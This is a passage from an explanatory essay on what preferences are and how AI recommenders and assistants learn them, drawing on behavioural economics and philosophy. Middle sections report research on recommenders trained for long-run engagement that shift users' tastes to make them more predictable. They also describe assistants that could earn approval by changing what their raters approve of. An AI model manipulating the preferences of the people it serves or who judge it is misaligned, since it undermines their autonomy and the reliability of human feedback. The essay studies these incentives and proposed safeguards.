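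Weber and Johnson hold that preferences are neither built from nothing each time nor completely fixed, so their theory doesn't imply that people can come to prefer just anything. Someone who has always hated the sound of a saxophone will have many bad memories of it to draw on, however the question is put. But the theory does suggest that a year of dance tracks could affect what our listener says she wants, because dance tracks will come to mind most easily.

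### Does practice uncover a preference?

The economist Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to discredit preference reversals, later argued that people do have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. Their first choices in an unfamiliar situation are often impulsive, but they choose more consistently as they get experience and feedback. On this view, the people in the casino experiment were at the beginning of that process.

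Market experiments give Plott some support. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated preference reversals by having people trade repeatedly, see the results and lose money whenever they were inconsistent. Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that one of those teams, Cox and Grether, reduced the reversals.

However, a gambler who loses 4 chips every time she contradicts herself has a reason to become consistent, whether or not she has discovered a preference. She could lower her price for the long shot or start choosing it, and either would stop the losses. To show that practice uncovers a preference, we would need to see people who start from different arbitrary points end up in the same place.

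Ariely and colleagues had people price the unpleasant tone nine times. They report that experience didn't reduce the anchor's influence. That counts against Plott, at least for annoying noises priced over a period of 25 minutes. He could reply that people have little use for a stable price for annoying noises, and get far more practice with things like coffee and rent.

Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, made a different objection, arguing that some preferences are *inherent*: they exist before anyone asks and don't depend on how the options are presented. A person may not know she has such a preference until she encounters something that satisfies it. For example, someone who has never heard a jazz trio might love the first one she hears, and it would be odd to say that the way the concert was offered to her created her enjoyment.

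Experiments on how preferences are constructed tend to miss preferences of this kind, because researchers choose options that are close in value. The two bets at the casino had the same average result. If one had offered 12 chips and the other 1,200, the wording of the question would hardly have mattered. Even the students who couldn't price a keyboard agreed almost unanimously that it was worth more than a trackball.

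The experiments therefore support a more limited claim than the third umpire's. People often have firm preferences between options that clearly differ in quality or that they have long experience with. They are more likely to construct a preference when the options are close or unfamiliar, when they have to trade one kind of benefit against another, or when they have to give a number. (Some psychologists study attitudes towards single things instead, but people's answers about those can also depend on the question.) When a recommender ranks two good films for someone who has seen neither, a small influence could therefore determine which one they prefer.

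### When the prediction changes the rating

Many services show users a predicted rating, such as "4.5 stars for you", and later ask them to rate the item. The services use these ratings to check and improve their predictions, which only works if seeing the prediction doesn't influence the user's rating. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reviews experiments in which the predictions did influence users' ratings.

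The researchers altered the predicted ratings before showing them, so some people saw predictions that were too high and others saw ones that were too low. Raising the prediction by one star raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars on average. The effect appeared for films, television programmes, songs and jokes. It also appeared when people rated a programme they had just watched, so poor memory alone doesn't explain it.

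They also asked participants how much they would pay for digital songs. One extra star in the predicted rating raised the price by almost 20 per cent, even when participants had to listen to a sample first. Tversky and colleagues' explanation for preference reversals, that dollar amounts influence answers given in dollars, can't fully explain this result, because the predictions were in stars and the prices in cents.

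The influence can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose the listener would rate an album 3 if she saw no prediction, but the service predicts 4. If an unintentional error has the same effect as the researchers' alterations, she will rate it 3.35. The service will measure an error of 0.65 stars when the actual error was 1, and will train on a rating that its own error has raised. A seller who could tamper with predictions could exploit the same effect.

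The experiments don't show whether people enjoyed the items more or only gave them higher scores. A listener who expects a great album may hear it differently, or she may be unsure what 3 stars means and use the prediction as a guide. The results with money suggest that people weren't just being polite, but people are also easily led when they name a price.

Changing how the prediction looks helps only a little. Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven designs and found that graphical displays reduced the bias compared with numbers, but none removed it. Showing an average of other users' ratings had about as much influence as a personal prediction. But when a service listed its recommendations without any ratings, they found no discernible bias. This suggests that services that want honest ratings could simply recommend the album without showing the predicted score.

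### Why a recommender gains from predictable users

A recommendation without a number still determines what people see, and over months that could change what they like. Training a system only to get the next click gives it no incentive to cause such changes, but training it for long-term engagement does, because changing a user may be a good way to raise her engagement later.

Suppose a music service earns a point whenever a listener finishes a track. Suppose also that she finishes 60% of tracks when it plays her a varied mix. When it plays only dance tracks, she finishes 50% of the first 100, then loses interest in other music and finishes 90% of the rest. Over 100 tracks, the mix earns 60 points and the dance tracks earn 50. Over 1,000 tracks, the mix earns 600 and the dance tracks earn 50 + 810 = 860. Training the service to maximise points over 1,000 tracks would therefore favour dance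 tracks, even though nobody at the company decided to narrow her taste.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe a general incentive for recommenders to change their users' preferences. A recommender can predict its users better by making them more predictable. Some tastes are also easier to satisfy, perhaps because the catalogue has more items that suit them, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

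Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this incentive with simulated users. They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle, and she valued items more the closer they lay to it. She usually picked items she valued, but with some randomness, as in the choice formula with β. The researchers reduced this randomness in certain parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users' tastes there. The users also adapted to what they expected the recommender to offer.

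They then trained recommenders and scored the items users picked against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The third set was meant to approximate how people would change without a recommender. Some recommenders were trained only on the first score. Others were trained on all three equally, which penalized them for moving users away from the second and third sets of tastes.

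| What the recommender maximised | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, training for the long run produced the most engagement, but users ended up with items that had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The system that considered only the next choice also shifted users' tastes, though less, so limiting a system to the next choice doesn't fully prevent such shifts.

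With the penalty, the items were far better by both other standards, but engagement fell by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though few companies would accept it willingly. The penalised system also scored higher by the users' original tastes than by their current ones.

A real designer couldn't look up users' tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to estimate them from past choices. Its estimates understated how bad the unpenalised system was but still ranked the penalised one above it. This method required them to assume how people's choices relate to their tastes, the assumption that causes so much trouble for inverse reinforcement learning.

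The users were simulated, and the researchers designed a setting in which a recommender would benefit from changing users' preferences. The results show that this incentive can produce large shifts and that a penalty can reduce them. Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet measured how much real recommenders change real people's preferences.

### Which changes are welcome?

Our listener wants her tastes to change. If a service helped her to love jazz, a penalty for moving her away from her original tastes would treat that as harm. Comparing her with someone who received random recommendations would be little better. If most of the catalogue is dance music, most random recommendations will be too, and the tastes they produce are not especially natural.

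Ashton and Franklin argue that to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones, we need to know people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. A guilty pleasure, for example, is something a person likes but wishes she didn't. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A system that got him to enjoy mushrooms would help him, while one that kept serving him what he already enjoys could keep him from developing the taste he wants.

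People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call *preference-change preferences* in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. The listener may be glad to acquire a taste for jazz by hearing good records and reading about them, but object if the service gives her that taste by secretly making her dance tracks sound worse.

A service could ask for consent. Ashton and Franklin suggest that, if it could predict how its recommendations would change a user, it could tell her beforehand, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred and let her choose which to keep. If she had watched several 1970s musicals one weekend, she could say whether that was a new passion or an exception.

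Meta-preferences also affect what counts as a considered preference. Franklin and colleagues point out that someone has to decide that calm, informed reflection is the right condition, and that some people feel most themselves when they are emotional. In their view, which conditions should count depends on the person's own meta-preferences. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so a vague wish to like opera needn't outweigh a strong dislike of it.

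But the obvious way to learn someone's meta-preferences is to ask, and the experiments on preference construction apply to those answers too. The same person might easily say yes to both "Would you like to broaden your taste?" and "Are you happy with the music you love?" Ashton and Franklin cite work suggesting that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For instance, a new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. This stability makes meta-preferences a better guide, but a system that needs a user's approval could still try to change them. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this and leave open how easy it would be.

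### Assistants that influence the people who judge them

An assistant trained on people's approval can earn it by giving better answers or by changing what people approve of. It has little chance to change what raters approve of in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a rater compares two answers and moves on. It has more chance if its developers train it on the approval of users who have talked to it every day for months. For example, if it gets them used to confident answers, they may begin to rate careful ones lower, and further training will then make the assistant's answers more confident.

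Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers can't avoid such influence and should therefore govern it. They mention people who come to rely emotionally on AI therapists and AI romantic partners. Their evidence from large experiments is less direct. In one, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people and shifted the emotions they expressed. This shows that a feed can influence its users, but a change in the emotions people express isn't necessarily a change in what they want.

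Kanwal and Tran build on a later framework by Carroll and others, in which a person's preferences are part of the world that an AI system can change. This makes it hard to decide which preferences should count. Suppose the listener now values a dance evening at 5 and a jazz evening at 2, but after a month of jazz she would value dance at 2 and jazz at 6. Introducing her to jazz is a mistake by her present tastes but a success by her later ones.

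The framework includes a cautious rule for such cases, under which a system acts only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences involved. This rule forbids the month of jazz, because it is worse than doing nothing by her present tastes. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the test, so a system that followed the rule would often do nothing. That would be a poor outcome for someone who had asked for help developing a new taste.

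They propose that a system should instead try to improve a person's well-being over time, within limits on how it may change her. They describe people as having several layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals to their sense of who they are and their values. One limit, *inner coherence*, restricts how much conflict the system may create between these layers. If D is the amount of conflict at time t, the total must stay below a set tolerance ε:

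Σ γᵗD ≤ ε,

where γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflicts less weight. A second limit, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the person should not, at the end, look back and wish that things had gone differently.

A service could meet both of these limits in a way that our listener would now hate. Her habit of playing dance tracks conflicts with her wish to be someone who knows jazz. The service could end the conflict by helping her get to know jazz, or by gradually persuading her that jazz is pretentious. If it persuaded her, she might have no regrets a year later.

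Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on the distortion of people's beliefs, and their proposal would have to depend mainly on these limits in this case. The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and a system would have to estimate almost everything in it, including D, from the behaviour and words of the person it was influencing. Asking the listener at the start how she would like to change, and recording her answer, would at least let the designers compare it with what she says a year later. An assistant that helps people form preferences openly, by giving them reasons and examples they can reject, would also be easier to check than one that alters what they see without telling them.

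## Does psychology do without preference, and does that matter?

A psychologist could explain why the listener played dance tracks last night without assuming that she ranks them above jazz. The explanation might be an attitude (she likes them), a goal (she wanted something lively to cook to), a habit (she always puts them on when she starts cooking), an emotion (she was feeling low) or the situation (they were at the top of the screen).

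If psychologists can explain most behaviour in this way, a system designed to learn and satisfy people's preferences relies on a concept that the science of behaviour hardly uses. The experiments on constructed preferences gave designers a reason to ask carefully. This objection is more serious because it implies that designers are looking for something people don't have, so neither more data nor better questions will help. In *Preferences and the Explanation of Social Behavior*, the sociologist Freese (2008) writes that "preference is not a cognitive concept" and expects psychologists to have little lasting use for it, except as something to explain.

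In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in detail for replacing the concept of preference with that of attitude. They think attitudes describe people better, certainly on public issues and perhaps in every area of life.

### What people might have instead

Economists sometimes need to put a price on things that nobody buys or sells, such as the survival of the whooping crane. They may ask people how much they would pay to protect it, then treat the answers as preferences. Kahneman and colleagues think someone who answers "$50" is only expressing how she feels about the bird, as she might with a rating or a frown. In their view, economists can't measure the crane's economic value this way, just as physicists couldn't measure the ether, the substance they once believed light travelled through.

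In psychology, an attitude is a tendency to evaluate one thing with some degree of favour or disfavour. People have attitudes to almost anything, including foods, strangers, historical figures and abstract ideas. Kahneman and colleagues hold that at the core of each attitude is a feeling, which can range from very negative to very positive. They list several ways in which attitudes differ from the preferences of economic theory:

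- An attitude concerns one thing at a time. The listener can like jazz without comparing it with dance music.
- An attitude depends on how someone describes the thing. People may feel differently about the same packet of meat if the label says "5% fat" or "95% fat-free".
- An attitude to a group of similar things often ignores how many there are.
- Two separate attitudes may not predict which of the two things a person would choose.

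A person with the preferences of economic theory would rank the meat itself, whatever its label, and her ranking would determine her choice.

### Thirty-seven causes and twenty-eight lawsuits

If dollar answers express attitudes, they should rank things in much the same order as other expressions of attitude do. Kahneman and Ritov tested this with 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium, a museum in San Francisco. They wrote headlines about 37 public issues, each with a proposed remedy. For example, one issue was the threat of pollution to the peregrine falcon, and the remedy was a special programme to protect it. Each visitor saw between 9 and 19 issues and answered one kind of question about them: how much they would pay for the remedy, how strongly they would support it politically, how important the problem was, or how much satisfaction they would get from contributing.

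The researchers ranked the 37 issues by the average answer to each question and calculated the correlations between the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two questions put the issues in the same order, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated.

| | Willingness to pay | Political support | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Political support** | .84 | | |
| **Importance** | .76 | .84 | |
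| **Satisfaction** | .84 | .87 | .85 |

Willingness to pay correlated between .76 and .84 with the other three measures. Each measure had a reliability between .85 and .90, so answers to different questions agreed almost as closely as one could expect repeated answers to the same question to agree.

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein did something similar with punitive damages, the extra money a court may order a company to pay as punishment. They invented 28 cases in which a product had injured someone, and showed ten to each of 899 adults eligible for jury service. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, some rated how severely it deserved punishment, and others set the damages in dollars. The ranking of the cases by dollar award correlated .80 with the outrage ratings and .92 with the punishment ratings.

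The questions weren't fully interchangeable. In further experiments, people were equally outraged whether the harm was mild or severe, but they wanted more punishment when it was severe. They also set higher damages for larger firms without being any more outraged or wanting a more severe punishment. Kahneman and colleagues therefore treat each answer as the sum of a shared feeling, something specific to the question, and error. The shared feeling accounts for most of the differences between issues.

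These correlations don't by themselves favour attitudes over preferences. If the museum's visitors had an ordinary ranking of the 37 remedies, we would also expect different questions to reveal it. The correlations also compare the averages of large groups, and individuals are less consistent. In another study the researchers describe, 190 people gave both ratings and dollar amounts for five environmental issues. Within one person's answers, the typical correlation was .69 between two ratings, but only .51 between a rating and a dollar amount.

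Kahneman and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the dollar scale, which people use very differently. In the museum study, differences between issues accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in dollar answers, compared with 8 to 16 per cent for the ratings. When the researchers kept only the order of each person's answers, the figures rose to 23 per cent for dollars and 26 to 28 per cent for the ratings. People's dollar answers were a useful guide to which causes they favoured, but a much weaker guide to what each cause was worth to them.

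### Birds, lakes and coral reefs

People's responses to quantity are harder to explain with ordinary preferences. Desvousges and others told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked how much they would pay for nets to prevent it. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups offered averages of $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

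An economist would expect each extra bird to be worth somewhat less than the one before, but would not expect the last 198,000 to add only $8. Other studies found similar results. People in four western American states would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect one. Kahneman and colleagues remark that polluters would benefit if cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes really satisfied the public's demand for clean lakes.

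They suggest that people picture a typical case, such as an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and answer according to how that makes them feel. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. If people judge music this way, a listener rating a playlist will think of a typical track, and may give the same rating whether the playlist lasts twenty minutes or five hours.

People respond to quantity when they see several amounts and can tell which are large, but they still tend to just add it to their other considerations. In one study, people judged the decline of various animals in a nature reserve. A steeper decline raised their concern by about the same amount whether or not they cared much for the species, although one would expect it to matter more for a species they loved.

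Comparison can also change how people rank things. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 museum visitors to rate the importance of two problems from 0 to 6, one after the other. One was damage to coral reefs, and the other was an increase in multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly.

| | Average rating when this problem came first | Average rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs | 3.78 | 3.62 |
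| Myeloma | 3.24 | 4.26 |

The researchers think that people who see only the reefs compare them with other environmental problems, among which they seem serious. People who see only myeloma compare it with other diseases, among which it seems fairly minor. People who see both notice that only myeloma concerns human health.

Which problem people favour can also depend on whether they offer money or choose between the two. In seven pairs that each combined an environmental problem with a health problem, 41 per cent of those who offered different amounts would pay more for the health problem. When other people had to choose which of the two projects to keep, 66 per cent of the choices favoured health. Choices and payments agreed when both problems were of the same kind.

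A service that sorts albums by star ratings could misjudge which one a listener would choose. She might give a disco album five stars because it is excellent disco, and a jazz album four because she has heard better jazz, but still choose the jazz album if she saw them together.

These results also weaken the case for abandoning preferences. Most people seem to have thought that health should come before the environment, but their answers showed this only when they compared the two. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that asking people which of several things they prefer may be better than asking them to consider issues one by one, as long as the comparison is broad and fair.

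All of this evidence comes from people's answers to hypothetical questions about public issues. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that such questions favour their theory, and that someone could accept it for those questions and still use the standard theory of choice for decisions with real consequences. They expect the idea to apply more widely. But few people have ever had to decide what a netted oil pond is worth, whereas our listener has heard thousands of songs and has to listen to what she chooses.

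### Goals

An attitude need not lead to action. The listener may like a singer for years and never look for her records. A goal is an outcome someone is trying to bring about, so it can explain why a person acts at all and why her actions fit together. If the listener searches for a concert, checks her father's diary and compares train times, her goal of taking him out on his birthday explains all three.

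Goals differ from preferences in how long they last. Once a listener has bought concert tickets, she has no more reason to look for concerts, but a service that mistook her searches for a taste might recommend them for months. A goal can also be met in different ways. If she plays dance tracks because she wants something lively while she cooks, a fast jazz record might do just as well, although her listening history contains nothing like it.

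People often have several goals at once, though, and can't pursue them all. Tonight the listener may want to hear something lively and also to get to know a slow jazz album a friend has lent her. Each goal explains why an option attracts her, but neither explains which one she will choose. To explain that, we have to compare the goals and say that one matters more to her tonight. Freese gives this as a reason why social scientists so often use the word "preference" rather than alternatives such as "desire", "goal", "value" or "need". The word also covers choices between options a person doesn't want, as when a commuter would rather stand on a crowded train than walk home in the rain.

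### Habits

A habit is a response triggered by a familiar situation, largely regardless of how valuable the response is now. It usually starts as something done for a reason. The listener may once have compared several playlists and decided that School Disco was best for cooking. After she has played it every evening for a year, getting out the chopping board may be enough to make her put it on, and she no longer compares it with other playlists.

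On an ordinary evening, nobody could tell this habit from a preference by watching her, but they could if something changed. If the service replaced the songs with poor cover versions, she would soon switch to another playlist if she were choosing it for the music, but out of habit she might keep starting it for weeks. If she cooked at a friend's house, she would still want School Disco if she preferred it, but the habit might not start without the kitchen and chopping board that trigger it.

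| Why she plays School Disco while cooking | A change that might stop her |
|---|---|
| Attitude: she likes it | She comes to feel differently about it, perhaps because of how someone describes it |
| Goal: she wants something lively | Another lively record is easier to find, or she finishes cooking |
| Habit: starting to cook triggers it | She cooks somewhere else, or the app's layout changes |
| Preference: she ranks it above the alternatives | She finds something she ranks higher |

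Most real cases are mixtures, and habits are rarely unaffected by costs. In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, the philosopher Guala (2019) gives a man's cocaine habit as an example of behaviour the theory of choice can't explain, because he takes the drug whatever it costs. Guala adds that he is simplifying, since even addicts usually respond somewhat to price.

Emotions and situations also affect choices, as when hunger changes which snack people order for next week. According to the philosopher Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, psychologists don't seem to dispute that people choose in different ways in different circumstances. One review she cites describes shoppers as having an "adaptive toolbox" of strategies, some of which take much more thought than others.

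### Which psychologists do without preference?

The objection is right about some branches of psychology. Social psychologists have long used attitudes to explain behaviour, and Kahneman and colleagues borrowed the concept from them. Researchers who study goals ask what starts and ends the pursuit of an outcome, and those who study habits ask what triggers a response. Both can often do this without assuming that a person has ranked her options.

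But it isn't true of the psychology of decision-making. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Tversky, who discovered and explained preference reversals, were psychologists who studied preferences. Kahneman himself had developed *prospect theory* with Tversky twenty years before he argued for attitudes. According to prospect theory, people value an outcome as a gain or a loss compared with some reference point, often their present situation, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. Someone might turn down a coin toss that would win her $120 or lose her $100 because the possible loss weighs more heavily. Guala points out that this theory still explains choices by what people prefer. Unlike the standard theory, it uses psychology to describe those preferences more accurately.

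Other researchers study animals' preferences. Guala describes experiments in which mice had to work for different kinds of water, and the amount of water they worked for fitted an economist's demand curve. Hermit crabs given electric shocks were more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one.

The fact that preferences can't be observed doesn't explain why psychologists avoid them, either. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) describes how psychology gave up *behaviourism*, the view that talk of mental states only redescribes behaviour. The linguist Noam Chomsky's 1959 criticism of it was especially influential. Children learning to talk hardly ever make certain grammatical mistakes that they would make if they learned by random trial and error. To explain such patterns, psychologists and linguists now readily refer to mental structures they can't observe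 directly.

Economists often use a person's preferences to explain what she chooses. Psychologists who study decisions more often explain how she came to have those preferences, perhaps by referring to her attitudes, memories or habits. Explaining preferences this way doesn't show that they are unreal, just as explaining why a glass is fragile doesn't show that it isn't fragile.

The objection is also aimed at a demanding kind of preference, a single ranking that stays the same however someone describes or presents the options. Kahneman and colleagues have good evidence that people lack such a ranking on unfamiliar public issues. But this evidence doesn't show that people never rank one thing above another, which is all that "preference" has to mean.

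### A ranking that includes everything

Hausman thinks economists can reasonably go on explaining choices by preferences. Economists usually use "preference" to mean an all-inclusive ranking, which he calls a *total subjective comparative evaluation*. If we know a person's ranking, what she believes about her options and what limits her, we can work out her choice without knowing how each consideration contributed to the ranking. The ranking doesn't have to be wise or well considered, and parts of it may rest on a whim.

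Hausman regards a complete and consistent ranking of everything as an idealisation that works well in some settings. For example, someone who has narrowed her search to three cars may have compared them thoroughly, and her ranking may stay the same until she buys one. He accepts that the approach is poor for studying how people deliberate, because it starts after they have finished deliberating.

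This is a good defence of explaining choices by preferences when the options are few and the situation is stable. Preferences can also help us predict choices in new cases. We can use someone's past votes to predict how she will choose between two new candidates only if we can infer from them something about which policies and personalities she prefers. The defence is weaker for a recommender, which has to rank thousands of items for a person who is cooking one hour and travelling the next. The idealisation leaves out shifts like those that Kahneman and colleagues found.

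It also provides little guidance about what is good for the person, because a ranking that takes everything into account will reflect motives like Erna's politeness over the last apple.

### A summary of choices

Hausman's ranking is a state of mind, and Thoma doubts that people have the states of mind his account requires. Suppose a woman usually drinks coffee but switches to tea before important meetings because coffee makes her nervous. If we say only that she prefers coffee to tea, her choices look inconsistent. To make them consistent, we have to say that she prefers coffee on a morning without a meeting to tea on such a morning, and we may have to add whether she is running late and whether there is enough coffee left for her flatmate.

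But on a calm morning she probably isn't thinking about meetings. She drinks coffee because she likes the taste. Thoma concludes that these very detailed preferences are a convenient description of what the woman chooses or would choose, and that we shouldn't treat them as things in her mind. We can use them to notice that meetings affect her choice, and then explain her behaviour by simpler attitudes, such as her liking for coffee and her wish to stay calm.

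On this view, psychologists and economists hardly disagree, because preferences summarise a person's choices, while her attitudes, goals and habits explain them. Thoma sees an advantage in *black-boxing* the causes, which means leaving them out of the theory. The same mathematics can then describe a careful shopper, someone acting from habit and a pigeon, as long as each chooses consistently. X's ranking model takes a similar approach, predicting replies and likes without requiring an account of why people reply.

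However, we can't leave out the mind entirely. In one of Guala's examples, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio and wrongly believes it is closed. Their choices look the same, though only Tony would be pleased to learn that Vesuvio is open. Thoma agrees that we have to describe the options as the person believes them to be.

A summary of choices can be enough for prediction, as long as the future resembles the past. If we had only watched the coffee drinker on calm mornings, we would wrongly expect her to drink coffee before a meeting. A summary also can't explain the choices it summarises. Freese points out that "I tend to choose vanilla" reports a regularity, not a cause. Thoma would look for the cause in attitudes and desires.

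### A real state behind the choices

Dietrich and List take the opposite view from Thoma, arguing that preferences are real features of people's minds, as electrons are of the physical world, even though we observe both only through their effects. They are replying mainly to the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defended a "mindless economics" in which both the evidence and the claims would be only about choices.

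Dietrich and List answer that the evidence for a theory is different from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist or a recommender may have only records of choices and still use them to learn about something other than choices. Researchers also find new kinds of data over time, so there is no reason to exclude what people say or how their bodies respond as evidence.

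Dietrich and List recommend that we accept, at least provisionally, whatever our best scientific theories refer to. This supports accepting preferences only if the best theories of behaviour refer to them. Under the psychological objection, they don't. The argument works well for the theory of choice, where preferences are central, but it can't show that this theory best explains why someone plays the same playlist every evening. Different accounts of a person's mind can also fit the same choices, which Dietrich and List acknowledge as a general difficulty in science.

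If they are right, "she chose jazz because she preferred it" can be a real explanation, though not a very detailed one. Freese makes a similar point about a woman who takes a scoop of vanilla ice cream. "She prefers vanilla" helps explain her choice, since she might have preferred chocolate and taken vanilla only because the chocolate was melting. But he doubts that scientists will ever find one brain state that all vanilla-lovers share. One may like the taste, another may think vanilla is healthier, and a third may dislike brown food.

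### One disposition with many causes

Guala takes a position between Thoma's and that of Dietrich and List. He treats a preference as a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, given what one believes. A disposition has some underlying cause, which may vary from case to case, but we can know about the disposition without knowing the cause. For example, people could predict that salt would dissolve in water long before anyone understood the chemistry.

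In Guala's example, Tony was once ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, the thought of it made him feel sick. The second time, he felt fine but remembered his illness and decided against it. The third time, he refused out of habit, without thinking about it. The refusals were caused by an emotion, a deliberate decision and a habit, but Guala thinks we can correctly say that Tony preferred not to eat pepperoni pizza each time.

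Guala's account is probably the best reply to the claim that psychology has replaced preferences with attitudes, goals and habits. If Guala is right, "preference" describes what a person is disposed to choose, and the other concepts describe what may produce that disposition, so they don't replace it.

The underlying cause still matters when we want to change something. Guala compares two cases in which preferences go round in a circle. In the first, someone is choosing between three cars:

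- Car X is the most comfortable, then Y, then Z.
- Car Z is the fastest, then X, then Y.
- Car Y has the best price, then Z, then X.

To save effort, she compares the cars in pairs and picks whichever is better on two of the three features. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. She therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

In the second case, a three-member university committee is filling a job. One member ranks the candidates Smith, Jones, Brown, another ranks them Brown, Smith, Jones, and the third ranks them Jones, Brown, Smith. The committee votes on two candidates at a time. Smith beats Jones by two votes to one, Jones beats Brown by two to one, and Brown beats Smith by two to one.

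The committee's preferences form the same kind of circle as the car buyer's, although each member has a consistent ranking. Presenting the cars differently or giving her more time might help the car buyer, but the committee needs a different voting rule. The same problem can arise for a recommender when a family shares one account. The account's record may alternate steadily between cartoons and crime dramas, a pattern that matches nobody's taste.

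On Guala's account, then, we can still predict the choices of many kinds of chooser and explain them in a general way. But the account doesn't show how far a prediction will hold when circumstances change. Tony's habit may fade in a country where the menus look different, whereas he would still remember being ill. The account also doesn't show whether a system should help someone act on a disposition. Someone who avoids a food because it once made her ill may want the system to respect that, but if she avoids it only out of habit, she may be grateful for help in breaking the habit.

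### Does anyone need a definition?

In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) rejects Hausman's definition of preferences as total comparative evaluations and argues that economics doesn't need a definition of that kind. He regards such evaluations as a useful model of economists' theory, one way of picturing what it could be about, but he doesn't think economists are committed to that picture.

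Much of what we have seen supports him. Hu and colleagues' television recommender recorded any viewing as a preference of 1. The method worked because that number had a clear role in their calculations, though nobody would accept it as an account of what a preference is.

Angner's argument is about economics, and designers of AI systems can use it only for part of their work. It can defend the use of preference in prediction, and a team that only predicts clicks doesn't need to settle what to call its numbers. But a team that offers advice, or tells users that its system gives them what they prefer, has to say whether it means their revealed, stated or considered preferences.

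### Dropping preferences altogether

The essayist Scott Alexander takes the more radical view that "preference" is only a label for tendencies. Our listener tends to play dance tracks when she cooks and tends to say "jazz" when someone asks about her taste. On this view, once we have described those tendencies and what triggers them, there is no further fact about which kind of music she really prefers. Philosophers call this position *eliminativism* because it removes preference from our account of the world instead of defining it.

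Guala also starts from tendencies, but he thinks they give us a good reason to keep the word "preference". The word fits some patterns of behaviour better than others. If the listener looks for jazz in several apps, pays more for it, and returns to it when something gets in her way, calling this a preference lets us predict what she will do in situations we haven't observed. If she only says "jazz" to one friend, describing that single tendency is more accurate. Freese advises using the concept where it helps and dropping it "unsentimentally" where something else works better.

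An eliminativist can predict behaviour, and perhaps explain it, by describing what causes each tendency, but giving advice this way is harder. If a user plays dance tracks but asks for jazz, both are tendencies, and the service can't work out from a list of tendencies which one to support. Armstrong suggests that we attribute preferences to people in order to help them, and that purpose could justify keeping the concept even if it names nothing in the brain.

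A service could try to use attitudes instead. Kahneman and colleagues think we can measure how much a person likes something under a particular description and in a particular context. The service might record that the listener likes "relaxed piano trios" a lot on Sunday mornings and hardly at all while cooking. Such records would probably be more accurate than a single ranking of everything in the catalogue. But the service can play only one track at a time, so even with exact records of how much she likes dance music and how much she wants to learn about jazz, it still has to put one of them first.

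## Which concepts predict behaviour best?

If attitudes, goals and habits describe people more accurately than preferences do, we might expect them to predict behaviour better too. Researchers have tested attitudes, intentions and past behaviour as predictors in hundreds of studies, and economists and psychologists have worked extensively on measuring risk preference. The results are hard to compare until we know what researchers were trying to predict in each study.

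### What counts as a good prediction

Suppose 70 out of 100 listeners put on dance music on Friday night. A model that gives every listener a 70 per cent chance of doing this predicts the group total exactly, but it can't be used to identify those 70. The total may be enough for someone planning a radio programme, but a music service has to predict what each listener will pick from thousands of tracks.

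Most of the psychological studies below take one behaviour, such as exercise, and test whether people with a more positive attitude towards it do more of it. Even a strong result wouldn't show how well attitudes predict whether a particular person will go for a run or watch a film tonight.

The choice of test data also matters. A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce the choices it was fitted to, including accidental ones, so a fair test uses choices it wasn't fitted to. A service could hold back some of last month's plays, which tests whether the model can predict similar plays. Holding back every play by certain listeners, or every play since the app's last redesign, makes for harder tests, and a model that passes the first test can fail them.

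Psychologists usually report their results as correlations, where 0 again means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the *variance explained*, the share of the differences between people in one quantity that the other accounts for. A correlation of .5 therefore explains 25 per cent of the variance.

### Attitudes and intentions

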